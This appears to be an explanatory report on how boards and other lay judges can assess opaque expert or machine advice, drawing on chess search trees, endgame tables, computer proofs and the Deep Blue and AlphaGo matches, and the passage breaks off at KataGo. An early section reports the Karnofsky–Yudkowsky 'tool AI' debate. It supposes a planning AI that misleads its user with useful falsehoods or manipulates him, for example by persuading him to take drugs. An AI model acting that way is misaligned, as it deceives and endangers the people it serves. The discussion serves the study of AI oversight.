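# Can a board trust a strategy it cannot follow? How people judge expert decisions that come without usable reasons

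## The question and what a lay judge can check

People make many decisions that they could not have worked out alone. Directors vote on mergers that bankers have priced, and patients consent to operations they could not perform. Philosophers treat the problem as part of the epistemology of testimony, which asks when one person may reasonably believe something on another's word. Socrates raises it in Plato's *Charmides*, where he wonders whether anybody can tell a real doctor from a man who only claims to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, found that too pessimistic and looked for evidence a layperson could obtain, though he did not claim a full solution.

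In this report, a lay judge is anyone who must accept or reject advice without the skill to produce it, whether one patient or a whole board. The adviser may be a human or a machine. Judging the advice is hardest when it is opaque, meaning that the lay judge cannot follow the reasons for it because they are too long, unstated or secret.

### A planner that only reports

A 2012 dispute about artificial intelligence shows the difficulty. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints one of his complaints, that the institute neglected the difference between an "agent" and a "tool". An agent acts in the world to maximise some quantity, while a tool works out information and displays it to a person,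 who decides what to do with it. Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can and leaves him free to ignore them.

He had sketched the design a year earlier in a written dialogue with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule, predicts and scores the outcome of each possible action, and picks the one with the best score. It then reports that action but does not carry it out, which is the important step for safety. The report would break the plan into parts and show the predicted consequences at different times and under different assumptions.

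In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered that the reporting step hides much of the difficulty. Suppose, he wrote, that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and you ask "Why?" The true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, with an estimate at the end of each. Or suppose a planning machine recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, and no human can verify that the protein will fold as predicted.

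Yudkowsky thought that requiring plans people can understand would move the problem to the explanation, because the machine would need a standard for choosing what to tell the user. One standard is that the user should end up with accurate predictions. In a commenter's example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The machine tells him he will certainly die soon, he despairs and kills himself, and the prediction comes true without his spending anything. If the standard is a good outcome regardless of accuracy, a useful falsehood may score better than the truth. If it is the user's happiness, the best-scoring message may be one that persuades him to take drugs. Yudkowsky's claim was that "make it understandable" is a specification with gaps of its own, not that any one of these failures was certain to occur.

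Karnofsky's reply in the comments has some force. He wrote that he couldn't understand a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but that the route on the screen helps him see what the program predicts and roughly why. He also proposed that a fixed routine should print the plan and answer questions about it, without being scored on how its output affects the reader. That would remove the incentive to mislead, if anyone could build it. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed routine could do the job, because every plan has an enormous number of consequences and somebody has to pick out the ones people care about. For example, two plans may both rescue his grandmother from a burning house while only one saves her music collection. A summary that leaves out the music would be accurate but would omit something she cares about.

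The map example proves less than Karnofsky wanted, though neither man spelled out why. A driver can confirm from a line on a map that the roads connect and that the route ends at the airport, but not whether another route is faster. For that he relies on the program, or on having arrived in good time before. This hardly matters for a drive to the airport, because a slightly slow route does little harm and he will make the trip again.

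Nobody in the thread compared the lay user with a board of directors or a chief executive. The closest was a commenter who was content to let software decide where products go on shelves but wanted it kept away from corporate strategy. The same commenter would not trust a black box that turned English requests into plans. Yudkowsky conceded that he had made little progress on saying precisely what is gained when a person approves a machine's suggestion, which is roughly the question a board faces when it votes on advice it cannot follow.

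### What is in the tree

A search tree consists of all the lines of play a program examines, branching at every possible move and reply. A very small one shows how a program gets a recommendation out of it. White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. A number scores each of the four final positions from White's point of view, so that high numbers favour White:

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Worth to White |
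|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| B | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Black will choose whichever reply is worse for White, so A is worth −2 and B is worth 0. White should therefore play B, even though A could lead to the most attractive position. Under this rule, called minimax, one player picks the maximum and the other picks the minimum. The program works backwards from the end of each line to the current move, repeating this step at every turn in a longer tree.

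A chess program cannot follow most lines of play to checkmate, so it stops at some point and estimates how good the position is. This estimate, called a heuristic evaluation, might add up the pieces on each side and adjust for things like the safety of the kings. Minimax then treats these estimates as though they were the results of finished games.

The tree grows very fast. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn, by the usual rough estimate, so looking 8 turns ahead, four for each player, gives 35⁸ lines, or about 2.25 trillion. A program doesn't need to examine all of them, because it can often reject a move before it has checked every reply. In the small tree above, once B has a value of 0, the reply to A that scores −2 is enough to reject A, and the +3 doesn't matter.

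Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out in 1975 how far this saving can go. To prove that a position is worth exactly some value, one has to show two things. White must have a way of playing that secures at least that value against every Black reply, and Black must have a way of playing that holds White to at most that value against every White move. For White's half, White needs only one chosen move at each of its four turns, but all 35 Black replies count at each of Black's four turns, which makes 35⁴ = 1,500,625 lines. Black's half needs the same number. Exactly one line belongs to both halves, the one in which each side follows its own plan, so the smallest tree that proves the value has

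35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1 = 3,001,249

final positions. A program attains this minimum only if it happens to try the best moves first.

The table lists these numbers next to the time a person would need to read the lines at one line a minute, eight hours a day, 260 days a year.

| What the reader wants to establish | Lines to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the tree | 2,251,875,390,625 | about 18 million years |
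| The exact value of the position | 3,001,249 | about 24 years |
| That one side's strategy meets every reply | 1,500,625 | about 12 years |
| That a claimed complete strategy fails | 1 | one minute |

The last row is the surprising one. If an adviser claims to have an answer to everything, a single line in which the adviser's own moves lead to a bad result refutes the claim, though a better strategy may exist. Finding that line may take an enormous search, but a judge who is given it can play it through on a board. Debate, in which two advisers with opposed interests attack each other's claims before a lay judge, tries to make use of this difference in difficulty between finding a refutation and checking it.

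These figures are for 8 turns. A game of forty moves a side has 80 turns, and even one side's strategy for such a game has 35⁴⁰ lines, a number with 62 digits.

### Why the tree is evidence and not proof

Suppose the position behind B in the earlier small tree, which has a score of 0, is really lost for White because Black wins the queen one move after the program's search ended. The recommendation would then be wrong even though the minimax arithmetic is correct, and nobody could detect the error from the tree alone. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect.

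So the 3,001,249 positions prove only that if the estimates at the ends of the lines are right, the position has this value. A lay judge could spend 24 years confirming every step and still not know whether the estimates were any good. The evidence for them comes from outside the tree, mostly from games the program won while relying on such estimates. That evidence can be very strong, but it is different in kind from a proof, and the judge could have had it without reading a single line. If every line ends in checkmate or a draw under the rules, no estimates are needed and the tree is a proof. Chess endgame tables achieve this for positions with few pieces.

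A company's strategy is much more like the estimated tree than the finished one. Its lines end in forecasts of sales or of a competitor's actions. The list of possible replies is also a guess, whereas in chess all 35 moves are known.

### Answer, argument, adviser

A lay judge can examine the answer itself, the argument for it, or the adviser who gives it, and can often check one without being able to check the others. Yudkowsky mentions Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians and programmers took about thirty years to establish that 20 moves always suffice and that some positions require all 20, but a child can check any particular solution by turning the faces and looking at the colours, without knowing the argument. The cancer protein is similar, and a little less hopeless than Yudkowsky suggests, because a laboratory can make the protein and test it even if no one can follow the folding calculation.

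Advisers who want acceptance can likewise do different things, and it helps to keep the words for them apart.

An expert explains a decision by giving reasons that the judge can follow. A good explanation lets the judge notice a false premise or a forgotten consequence, and it may also be useful for the next decision. But every explanation leaves some things out, and even a clear and persuasive one can be wrong.

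A proof settles a claim, so a judge who has one may be fully entitled to believe the result without understanding why it holds. Some proofs are certificates, which are records that a simple, trusted procedure can confirm without repeating the search that found the result.

To vouch is to give grounds for believing the adviser. "She has been right about this eleven times out of twelve" is vouching. So is a mathematical guarantee about a method. Yudkowsky notes that weighted A*, a standard route-finding technique, comes with a proof that its routes are never longer than a known multiple of the shortest one. If the program has no bugs and the road data are correct, the proof covers your trip to the airport, but only because it covers every trip.

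Much confusion about opaque advice comes from asking for one kind of account and accepting another. A board that asks "why?" usually wants an explanation, but it may get a summary written afterward by someone who reached the conclusion another way. That summary deserves some weight as a description of the plan, but it may deserve none as a report of what produced the recommendation.

In this report, checking an answer is easier than producing it when the judge has a procedure that reliably separates right answers from wrong ones and takes far less labour and skill than finding the answer would. The procedure may also use a record supplied with the answer. A check can be impractical because it takes too much labour or too much skill. The 1.5 million lines of a complete strategy take little skill to read if they end in clear wins or draws, but there are far too many for a person to get through,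 though a computer that the judge trusts could do it quickly. A two-page argument in an unfamiliar science takes little labour to read, but checking it takes skill that a lay judge lacks.

The definition applies to a single claim, but a recommendation usually contains several. It is easy to check that a route reaches the airport, but harder to check that it is the fastest, because that depends on all the other routes. Advice to a board nearly always claims that the proposed course is better than the alternatives, which is hard to check because the board never sees the results of the alternatives it rejects.

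### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A lay judge who can check neither the answer nor the argument can still assess the adviser. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) describes the choice in similar terms: the novice can try to settle the issue personally or can assess the reliability of the people testifying. It calls the first option extremely unpromising, because the experts' training is assumed to give them the advantage. Specialists avoid this difficulty when they judge one another, since each can compare a colleague's opinions with his own, but a novice has no opinions in the field worth comparing.

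Goldman's model is the juror, who did not see the crime but can find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. In another of his examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. In both cases, the listener can judge the speaker without knowing anything about the crime or the cars.

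For experts in intellectual matters Goldman lists five kinds of evidence within a novice's reach.

A lay judge can first compare the arguments each expert gives for his own view and against his rival's. A novice who cannot judge the premises may still notice that one expert has answered every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. This is weak evidence, because arguing fluently is a different skill from being right. In the thread under Yudkowsky's reply, one reader felt like an ordinary voter at a political debate, swayed back and forth by each point that sounded sensible, and another admitted that they could judge only presentation and style. The evidence is weaker still if the adviser, human or machine, chose the argument for its effect on the listener.

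Further experts may agree with one side, but how much their agreement adds depends on how independent they are. By Bayes' rule, a second adviser's agreement multiplies the odds that the advice is good by the probability that they would agree with good advice, divided by the probability that they would agree with bad advice. If an adviser who works the problem out afresh would agree with good advice 80 per cent of the time and with bad advice 40 per cent of the time, their agreement doubles the odds. A disciple who repeats whatever the first adviser says is certain to agree either way, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true of ten such disciples, or of a second copy of the same chess program.

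A novice can also consult experts in judging other experts, whom Goldman calls meta-experts. Degrees, licences and professional accreditation count as this kind of help, because each records a past appraisal of the expert. But they mostly certify general competence, so the novice still has to ask whether whoever granted them could follow this particular recommendation any better than the novice can.

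Interests and biases are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Someone who knows nothing about finance can see that a banker whose fee depends on a deal closing has a reason to recommend it. But the presence or absence of a motive does not show whether the advice is good. To check a machine for bias, an outsider would ask what its builders selected it for. A system that scored well by winning users' approval has a bias something like the banker's.

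Finally, a novice can check the adviser's track record, meaning their past recommendations and how they turned out. Goldman thinks this may be the best evidence a novice has. This evidence is useful because anyone can later check some claims that only a specialist could assess beforehand. Most people cannot calculate when an eclipse will occur, for example, but anyone can see whether it happens when predicted. The novice must be able to judge the outcomes and have enough of them to rule out luck. The past cases must also resemble the present one, and a company considering the largest acquisition in its history may have no such cases to look at.

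Goldman's problem is a choice between two experts who disagree. A board often hears only one adviser and has to decide whether the advice is good enough to act on, which is harder than judging which of two advisers is more credible. The adviser's arguments also lose most of their value to the board, because nobody in the room has both the skill and the motive to attack them. The board can pay for a rival opinion, but it then has to make sure that the rival worked independently.

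## Chess endgame tables and computer proofs

An endgame table is a computed list that gives the result, under perfect play, of every chess position with a few given pieces. The results are exact, so a player who copies moves from the table cannot make a mistake in the positions it covers, but the table doesn't include reasons for the moves.

The best-known story about such a table comes from Donald Michie, a British researcher in artificial intelligence. It opens his *Human Window on the World* (1985) and appears in much the same words in the earlier *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984). Ken Thompson, a programmer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had computed the ending of king and queen against king and rook, about four million positions, and he brought the table to a computing conference in Toronto in 1977. The side with the queen can win from all but a few starting positions,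 and masters expect to do so against any human opponent. Thompson invited Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, to demonstrate the win against the machine.

Berliner and Day tried many times to win with a queen against the machine's rook and failed, although every position they faced was a win. Players learn to keep the rook beside the king, which protects it from the queen, but the machine repeatedly separated the two, and they could never exploit this. Whenever they asked what the strategy was, the answer was "It's in the table."

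In his first report of the episode, quoted by van Emden and Vellino in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, Michie notes that a human teacher might tell the masters that at this stage White must drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. The table had a move for every position but no general advice like this. It covered both sides, so Berliner and Day could have won every game by looking up the queen's moves as well, without understanding any more than before.

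Other strong players had the same experience. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* recalls a tournament in New Jersey where top players called the win quite easy and then failed repeatedly. The American grandmaster Walter Browne played two games against Belle, Thompson's chess computer. DavidMMIX's *Browne v Belle* and Rubery's *MARK RUBERY CHESS* both date the games to 1978. Under the fifty-move rule, a player may claim a draw if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. In the first game, Browne could have won the rook or given mate within 31 moves, but after 45 he saw that he would not win within the limit and conceded the draw. He studied the ending, played from a different starting position later that month, and captured the rook on move 50.

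So a master could learn from the table by practising and by examining its moves. The grandmaster John Nunn later worked out much of what Berliner and Day had asked for. He divided the win into stages and found that the hardest part is overcoming a defence in which the rook stays on the defender's third rank. White breaks this defence by withdrawing the queen from a square where it seems to dominate the board, and Nunn thinks a player has to know this method in advance. A player can know that the position is won and still fail to win it. In 2006 two grandmasters, Alexander Morozevich and Dmitry Jakovenko, drew a game in which the side with the queen had a winning position until almost the end.

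### Building a table backwards

Thompson's program started from finished games and worked back, a method that programmers call retrograde analysis. For White's wins it goes like this:

1. List every legal arrangement of the pieces twice, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark the positions in which Black is in checkmate.
3. Mark every position from which White has a move to one of those. White mates in one there.
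4. Find the positions in which Black has legal moves and every one of them leads to a marked White win. Mark them as lost for Black.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, going one move further from mate each time, until a pass finds nothing new.

The program does the same for Black's wins, and the remaining positions are draws. A capture leads to a smaller ending, so the program must already have the table for king and queen against king.

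In one position from that smaller table, White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7, Black has a king on c8, and it is White's move. The table gives mate in two, starting with White's king moving to c6. A reader can check this by looking up the position after that move. Black's king can go only to b8 or d8, and the table gives mate in one after each, with the queen moving to b7 or d7 respectively. Anyone who knows the rules can see that Black's king then has no escape. A quick look at White's other first moves confirms that none of them mates immediately.

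If every entry agrees with its neighbours, the table is right. Agreement for a single entry is weak evidence, because it and its neighbours could all be wrong together. When every entry passes, each win leads to a shorter win and finally to checkmate. Each draw must offer the side to move no win and at least one way to keep the draw, unless it is already stalemate. A person checking one entry a minute, in the working hours assumed earlier for the search tree, would need about 32 years to check Thompson's table. A computer can do it quickly, using a program that can be much simpler than the one that built the table. Someone else can also build the table from scratch. The German mathematician Thomas Ströhlein had already computed this ending for a thesis in 1970.

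### A mate in 545 moves

Researchers at Moscow State University completed tables for seven-piece endings in 2012. The tables cover about 424 trillion positions and fill 140 terabytes. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) reports that in one of the positions White needs 545 moves to force mate. Nobody has completed the eight-piece tables, which may well contain longer mates.

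Masters have learned from these tables that some endings they had thought drawn are wins, and they can look up the best move in any listed position. But the tables don't give them a plan for 545 moves that anyone could remember or carry out. Some seven-piece wins also go more than 500 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and in a tournament the fifty-move rule would let the defender claim a draw after fifty such moves. The chess authorities at first raised this limit for certain endings, then dropped the exceptions as computers found ever longer wins. A table that ignores the rule can therefore list a position as won when it would be a draw in a tournament.

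Michie wanted programs to work inside what he called the human window, which van Emden and Vellino explain as the range of methods a person can both understand and use. A person could use an endgame table printed like a telephone directory, but could not make sense of it. A program that contains only the rules of chess and searches every line is easy to understand, but impossible to carry out by hand. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* studies a method that falls inside the window, for the simpler ending of king and rook against king. White keeps shrinking the "room", the rectangle of squares open to Black's king. A person can remember this method, and a computer can check it in all 175,168 positions with White to move.

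Michie thought the matter urgent because of places like the Hoogovens steelworks in the Netherlands. In 1975 the company installed a highly automated rolling mill, and output fell. The operators could not follow what the control program was doing. At first they were tempted to interfere when it was working well. After they learned to stand back, they intervened too late when it was working badly. According to Michie and Johnston, the operators sometimes left the control stations unmanned.

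Chess tables are an odd example of this danger, though, because a verified table makes no mistakes within its rules. The operators needed to understand the program because it could fail and they were supposed to notice. Nobody has to supervise a verified table, and a player who only wants to win loses nothing by not understanding it. The need for an explanation depends a good deal on how likely the adviser is to be wrong.

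### The four colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar argument at about the same time. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They showed that every map contains at least one of well over a thousand configurations, and that none of these can occur in a smallest map needing five colours. The second part took a computer more than a thousand hours, and no human could repeat it by hand.

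In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected to the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem because nobody had gone through all of it. An ordinary proof, he argued, is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through the whole proof and be convinced by what is there. He accepted the theorem but thought that mathematicians now knew it partly by experiment, relying on evidence that computers work reliably. He compared these mathematicians to imaginary Martians whose greatest mathematician, Simon, has proved so much that his colleagues begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof.

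Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people survey an argument to find out whether it is a proof, but that surveying is not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, a computer is just a new way of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that ordinary proofs already contain calculations, and that anyone who accepts a long multiplication relies on experience of how rarely the calculator, whether a machine or a colleague, makes mistakes.

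These are good replies about the word "proof", but they don't help a lay judge decide when to believe Simon. The part of the work that Appel and Haken had checked by hand was fallible too. In 1981 a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found an error in it, which they repaired. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced that he had checked the whole proof, including the computation, with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. After that, nobody had to take Appel and Haken's program on trust. A judge who can't follow Simon's reasoning could still believe him if he wrote out his grounds in a form that a careful clerk could check.

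### The Pythagorean triples certificate

*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) is an extreme example of a computer proof. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. The American mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for the answer. The answer is no, because such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

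A single valid colouring proves that 7,824 is possible, and a computer can check it in a second. Proving that 7,825 is impossible requires ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with 2,356 digits.

Heule and colleagues first turned the question into simple rules. Each triple has two rules, one requiring at least one of its numbers to be red and the other requiring at least one to be blue. The program that writes out these rules has 19 lines, so a person can check it by reading. They then removed triples containing a number that occurs in no other remaining triple, since that number can take whatever colour is needed. Because red and blue are interchangeable, the team could also fix the colour of one number, 2,520, in advance.

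A program then split the problem into cases by picking a number and considering it first as red and then as blue. Each choice forces others (if 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue), and the program tried to pick numbers whose colors would force many others. It stopped at exactly one million cases, each described by between 12 and 49 choices. It then split these into billions of smaller cases, and a second program showed that every one was impossible. This took about two days on 800 processor cores.

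The splitting depended on guesswork. Heule and colleagues hand-tuned the "magic" constants that determined which number the program tried next, which cut the estimated work from 300,000 processor hours to 35,000. They had no proof that the constants were good, but they didn't need one. The finished proof doesn't refer to the constants, so a bad constant, unlike a bad estimate in a chess program, only wastes time.

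For each case the solver wrote its proof as a long list of new rules, and a separate program checked them one by one. Suppose the rules so far include "A or B is red" and "A is red or B is blue", and the next rule is "A is red". The checker assumes that A is blue. The first rule then forces B to be red and the second forces it to be blue, which is a contradiction, so the checker accepts the new rule. It only follows forced consequences like these. The format also allows some rules that don't follow from the earlier ones, if a similar test shows that adding them cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable. Fixing the colour of 2,520 is one such step. Each case ends in a contradiction, and a further proof shows that the million cases cover every possibility.

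The proofs took up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 after compression, which was still too much to share. Heule and colleagues therefore published a 68-gigabyte certificate that describes the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proofs in about 13,000 processor hours and check them in another 16,000. The total of 29,000 hours is not much less than the original 35,000. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second verification, in which solving the cases again took 508 processor days and checking them took 2,608, partly because the checker was itself a program with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The certificate therefore saves very little work, but it reduces the skill and trust needed, since the judge can ignore how clever or honest the solver was and rely on a much simpler program.

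In every successful colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, and 625 and 7,800 have the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², the number 7,825 can have neither colour. Anyone can confirm those sums with a calculator. The argument seems to explain why the colouring fails at 7,825, but Heule and colleagues can offer only the computation as the reason the four numbers must have those colours. They leave open whether a human-readable proof exists.

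### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, nearly all written by a model it had not released. They form 372 families of related results and came out of a test with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 per cent of the main results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

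The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more, as Mint reports in *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it. Infobae credits outside experts with catching the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs without Lean versions.

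Readers who could not judge the mathematics might have turned to the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted, but press reports disagreed about the group's position. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that the group confirmed the results, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that it has not endorsed them. The second account is easier to believe, since OpenAI had asked the group how to publish the work, and nobody could have refereed hundreds of papers that fast.

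Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. These failures hardly matter for a result with a sound Lean proof, because the proof is valid however often the model fails elsewhere. Without such a proof, a reader has to rely on the model's track record, and can learn little about how often the model is wrong from results the company chose to publish.

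Lean guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the accepted axioms. Someone still has to confirm that the statement means what the manuscript claims. "Every supplier who signed our contract delivered on time" is true if no supplier signed, and a mathematical theorem can be empty in the same way if nothing satisfies its conditions. Detecting this requires someone who knows the subject. The Pythagorean proof also depends on a correct translation, and *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* claims that the theorem is proved only "provided that its encoding as a propositional formula is correct". That encoding is easier to check because it is 19 lines long and a schoolchild can understand the question.

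### What a company could certify

Some business advice can come with a certificate. Suppose a workshop makes tables and chairs. A table earns £30 and uses two planks and one hour of labour, while a chair earns £20 and uses one plank and one hour. The workshop has 100 planks and 80 hours. An adviser recommends 20 tables and 60 chairs, which uses up everything and earns £1,800. Is there a better plan? Write t for the number of tables and c for the number of chairs. The limits are

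2t + c ≤ 100 (planks)

t + c ≤ 80 (hours)

Add the two lines and multiply by ten, and the result is

30t + 20c ≤ 1,800.

The left side is the profit, so no plan can earn more than £1,800. A director can check this in a minute without knowing how the adviser found the plan or looking at any alternatives. The certificate for a factory with thousands of limits has the same form, with one multiplier for each limit, provided that profits and limits are all simple sums like these. A computer can also check whether a delivery schedule is feasible, or whether a company keeps within its loan conditions on a given set of forecasts.

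The proof assumes that the chairs will sell and keep earning £20 each. If a rival halves its prices, the certificate remains valid but the workshop loses money. The chess authorities changed their rules rarely and in public, whereas a competitor can change the workshop's market conditions without telling anyone. The proof also doesn't cover renting out the building or buying the rival, because nobody put those options into the model, and a board's largest decisions are usually about such options. An adviser who calls a plan provably optimal may be right, but the directors should spend their time on who chose the limits and where the £30 and the £20 came from.

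## Deep Blue's rook move and AlphaGo's move 37

Most advice comes without proof that it is right, so someone who can't follow it has to rely on what they know about the adviser. This is difficult when a strong adviser does something that looks wrong. In 1997 the world chess champion seems to have mistaken a programming error in Deep Blue for deep calculation. In 2016 a professional Go commentator at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake, though experts now admire it.

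### Which move was the bug?

Garry Kasparov played six games against IBM's Deep Blue in New York in May 1997. He won the first game but lost the match 3½ to 2½. Deep Blue was already losing the first game when, on its 44th move, it moved a rook to d1 for no reason that anyone could see. Kasparov advanced a pawn, and Deep Blue's team resigned.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, explained the rook move to the statistician Nate Silver for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). According to a news report copied on MacSurfer, he said a bug left the program unable to select a move, so it fell back on a random one. Campbell later told UALR Public Radio (2014) that Deep Blue had been calculating a move to prolong the game and switched to a completely different one "at the last second". The team fixed the bug after that game, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue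 vs Kasparov*.

Popular accounts often put the bug in the second game. TIME links it to a move so unlike a machine's that Kasparov suspected IBM of cheating. Klint Finley, writing in Wired in 2012, noticed that accounts differed on which game it was, but he applied the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's praise of "an incredibly refined move" to the rook move Campbell had explained. Seirawan was describing "defending while ahead", and Deep Blue was not ahead when it played the rook move. He must have meant the second game, in which Deep Blue passed up an attack with its queen and shut down Kasparov's counterplay.

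That game can be explained without a bug. The Conversation describes how the team learned, from grandmaster Joel Benjamin's work training Deep Blue, that it can be better to gather pieces behind a closed file before choosing when to open it. They rewrote the program accordingly. In the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, one participant reports that most later chess programs find the disputed move within seconds, though they keep switching between it and the queen move. Kasparov resigned in a position that Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls possibly drawn. He withdrew his suspicion of cheating in his book *Deep Thinking* (2017).

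How Kasparov interpreted the rook move is less certain. Frederic Friedel, his computer adviser, wrote that they reviewed the position that evening and decided Deep Blue had probably found a forced mate twenty or more moves away in the more natural line. Silver argues that this false impression of depth damaged Kasparov's confidence for the rest of the match. In ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, Silver calls the move "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good". Campbell was more careful, telling Silver only that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue".

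Kasparov did play badly. University at Buffalo's *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* puts his play about 200 rating points below his usual form. But he had also lost the second game, learned that he might have drawn it, and begun to suspect his opponents of cheating, and any of these could have hurt his play. An engineer who was there says the bug was real, but its effect on the match remains a guess. Boyd (2015) doubts that anyone will ever fully understand how the rook move affected Kasparov.

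### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, played five games against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth line. Players normally avoided such a move because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side.

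According to an article from that month, copied on cur.at, one of the two English-language commentators called it "a very surprising move", and the other replied, "I thought it was a mistake." Google Arts & Culture quotes a more favourable line, "I think we're seeing an original move", but the commentator was checking his screens for an error as he said it. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, found the move inhuman at first but then began to call it beautiful.

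AlphaGo had learned partly by predicting the moves of strong human players, so its builders could look up how likely a human was to choose move 37. Gigaom reports that the probability was about 1 in 10,000. This figure measures only how unusual the move was, though people often repeat it as if it measured brilliance. A terrible blunder could score just as low. The program gave similar odds to Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won.

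Lee later called move 37 creative and beautiful. Michael Redmond, an American professional who commentated on the match, reviewed the second game for the American Go Association under the title "AlphaGo's Exquisite Game". According to Gigaom, the move won the game, but the University at Buffalo article disagrees, citing expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterward. AlphaGo's estimate showed a steady advantage in the closing phase. The article raises the question of who, apart from AlphaGo, could now check the human commentators.

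The same uncertainty arose in the last game. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) describes an early move by AlphaGo that seemed wrong but may have been a good new idea. AlphaGo won, but that didn't settle whether the move was good, because a strong player can win despite an error.

### How much a strange move should tell an onlooker

Bayes' rule helps to explain why experts could be wrong in both directions. Suppose that a strong program makes 1,000 moves in front of expert onlookers. The numbers here are invented:

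| Kind of move | How many | How many look strange |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the onlookers can see | 20 | 10 |
| Mistake | 5 | 4 |
| Ordinary good move | 975 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 |

Before seeing a move, an onlooker should give it a 2 per cent chance of being deep and a 0.5 per cent chance of being a mistake. If the move looks strange, these chances rise to 50 per cent and 20 per cent, since 10 of the 20 strange moves are deep and 4 are mistakes. Both rise because almost no ordinary moves look strange.

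Strangeness does much less to separate depth from error. The odds of depth against error start at 20 to 5, or 4 to 1. Half of the deep moves look strange, and so do four-fifths of the mistakes, so the new odds are

4 × (0.5 ÷ 0.8) = 2.5 to 1.

The move's strangeness has slightly weakened the case that it was deep. Onlookers should still favour that explanation, but only because this program sees further than they do four times as often as it makes a mistake. If there were 5 deep moves and 20 mistakes, and everything else stayed the same, the odds would be more than 6 to 1 that a strange move was a mistake, even though the onlookers would have seen the same thing on the board.

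So besides knowing that an adviser is strong, an onlooker needs to know how often it sees further than other experts, and how often it fails, in positions like this one. Deep Blue was losing when it played the rook move, and in a losing position a deeper search can find little except a way to last longer. Its engineers were also still changing the program during the match, which made a bug more likely than in a finished product. Kasparov had reason to take the possibility of an error seriously, though that is easy to say in hindsight.

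Unlike the engineers, Kasparov couldn't examine the program to find out what had happened. He asked for the program's logs from the second game, but IBM published them only after the match.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Researchers can check move 37 with later Go programs. The one they use most is KataGo, which its developer, David Wu, released in 2019. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches ahead from the current position. It learned mainly by playing against itself. When it examines 512 positions before each move, its estimated rating is over 600 points above the best human's. By the standard rating formula, it would win about 97 of 100 games against that player.

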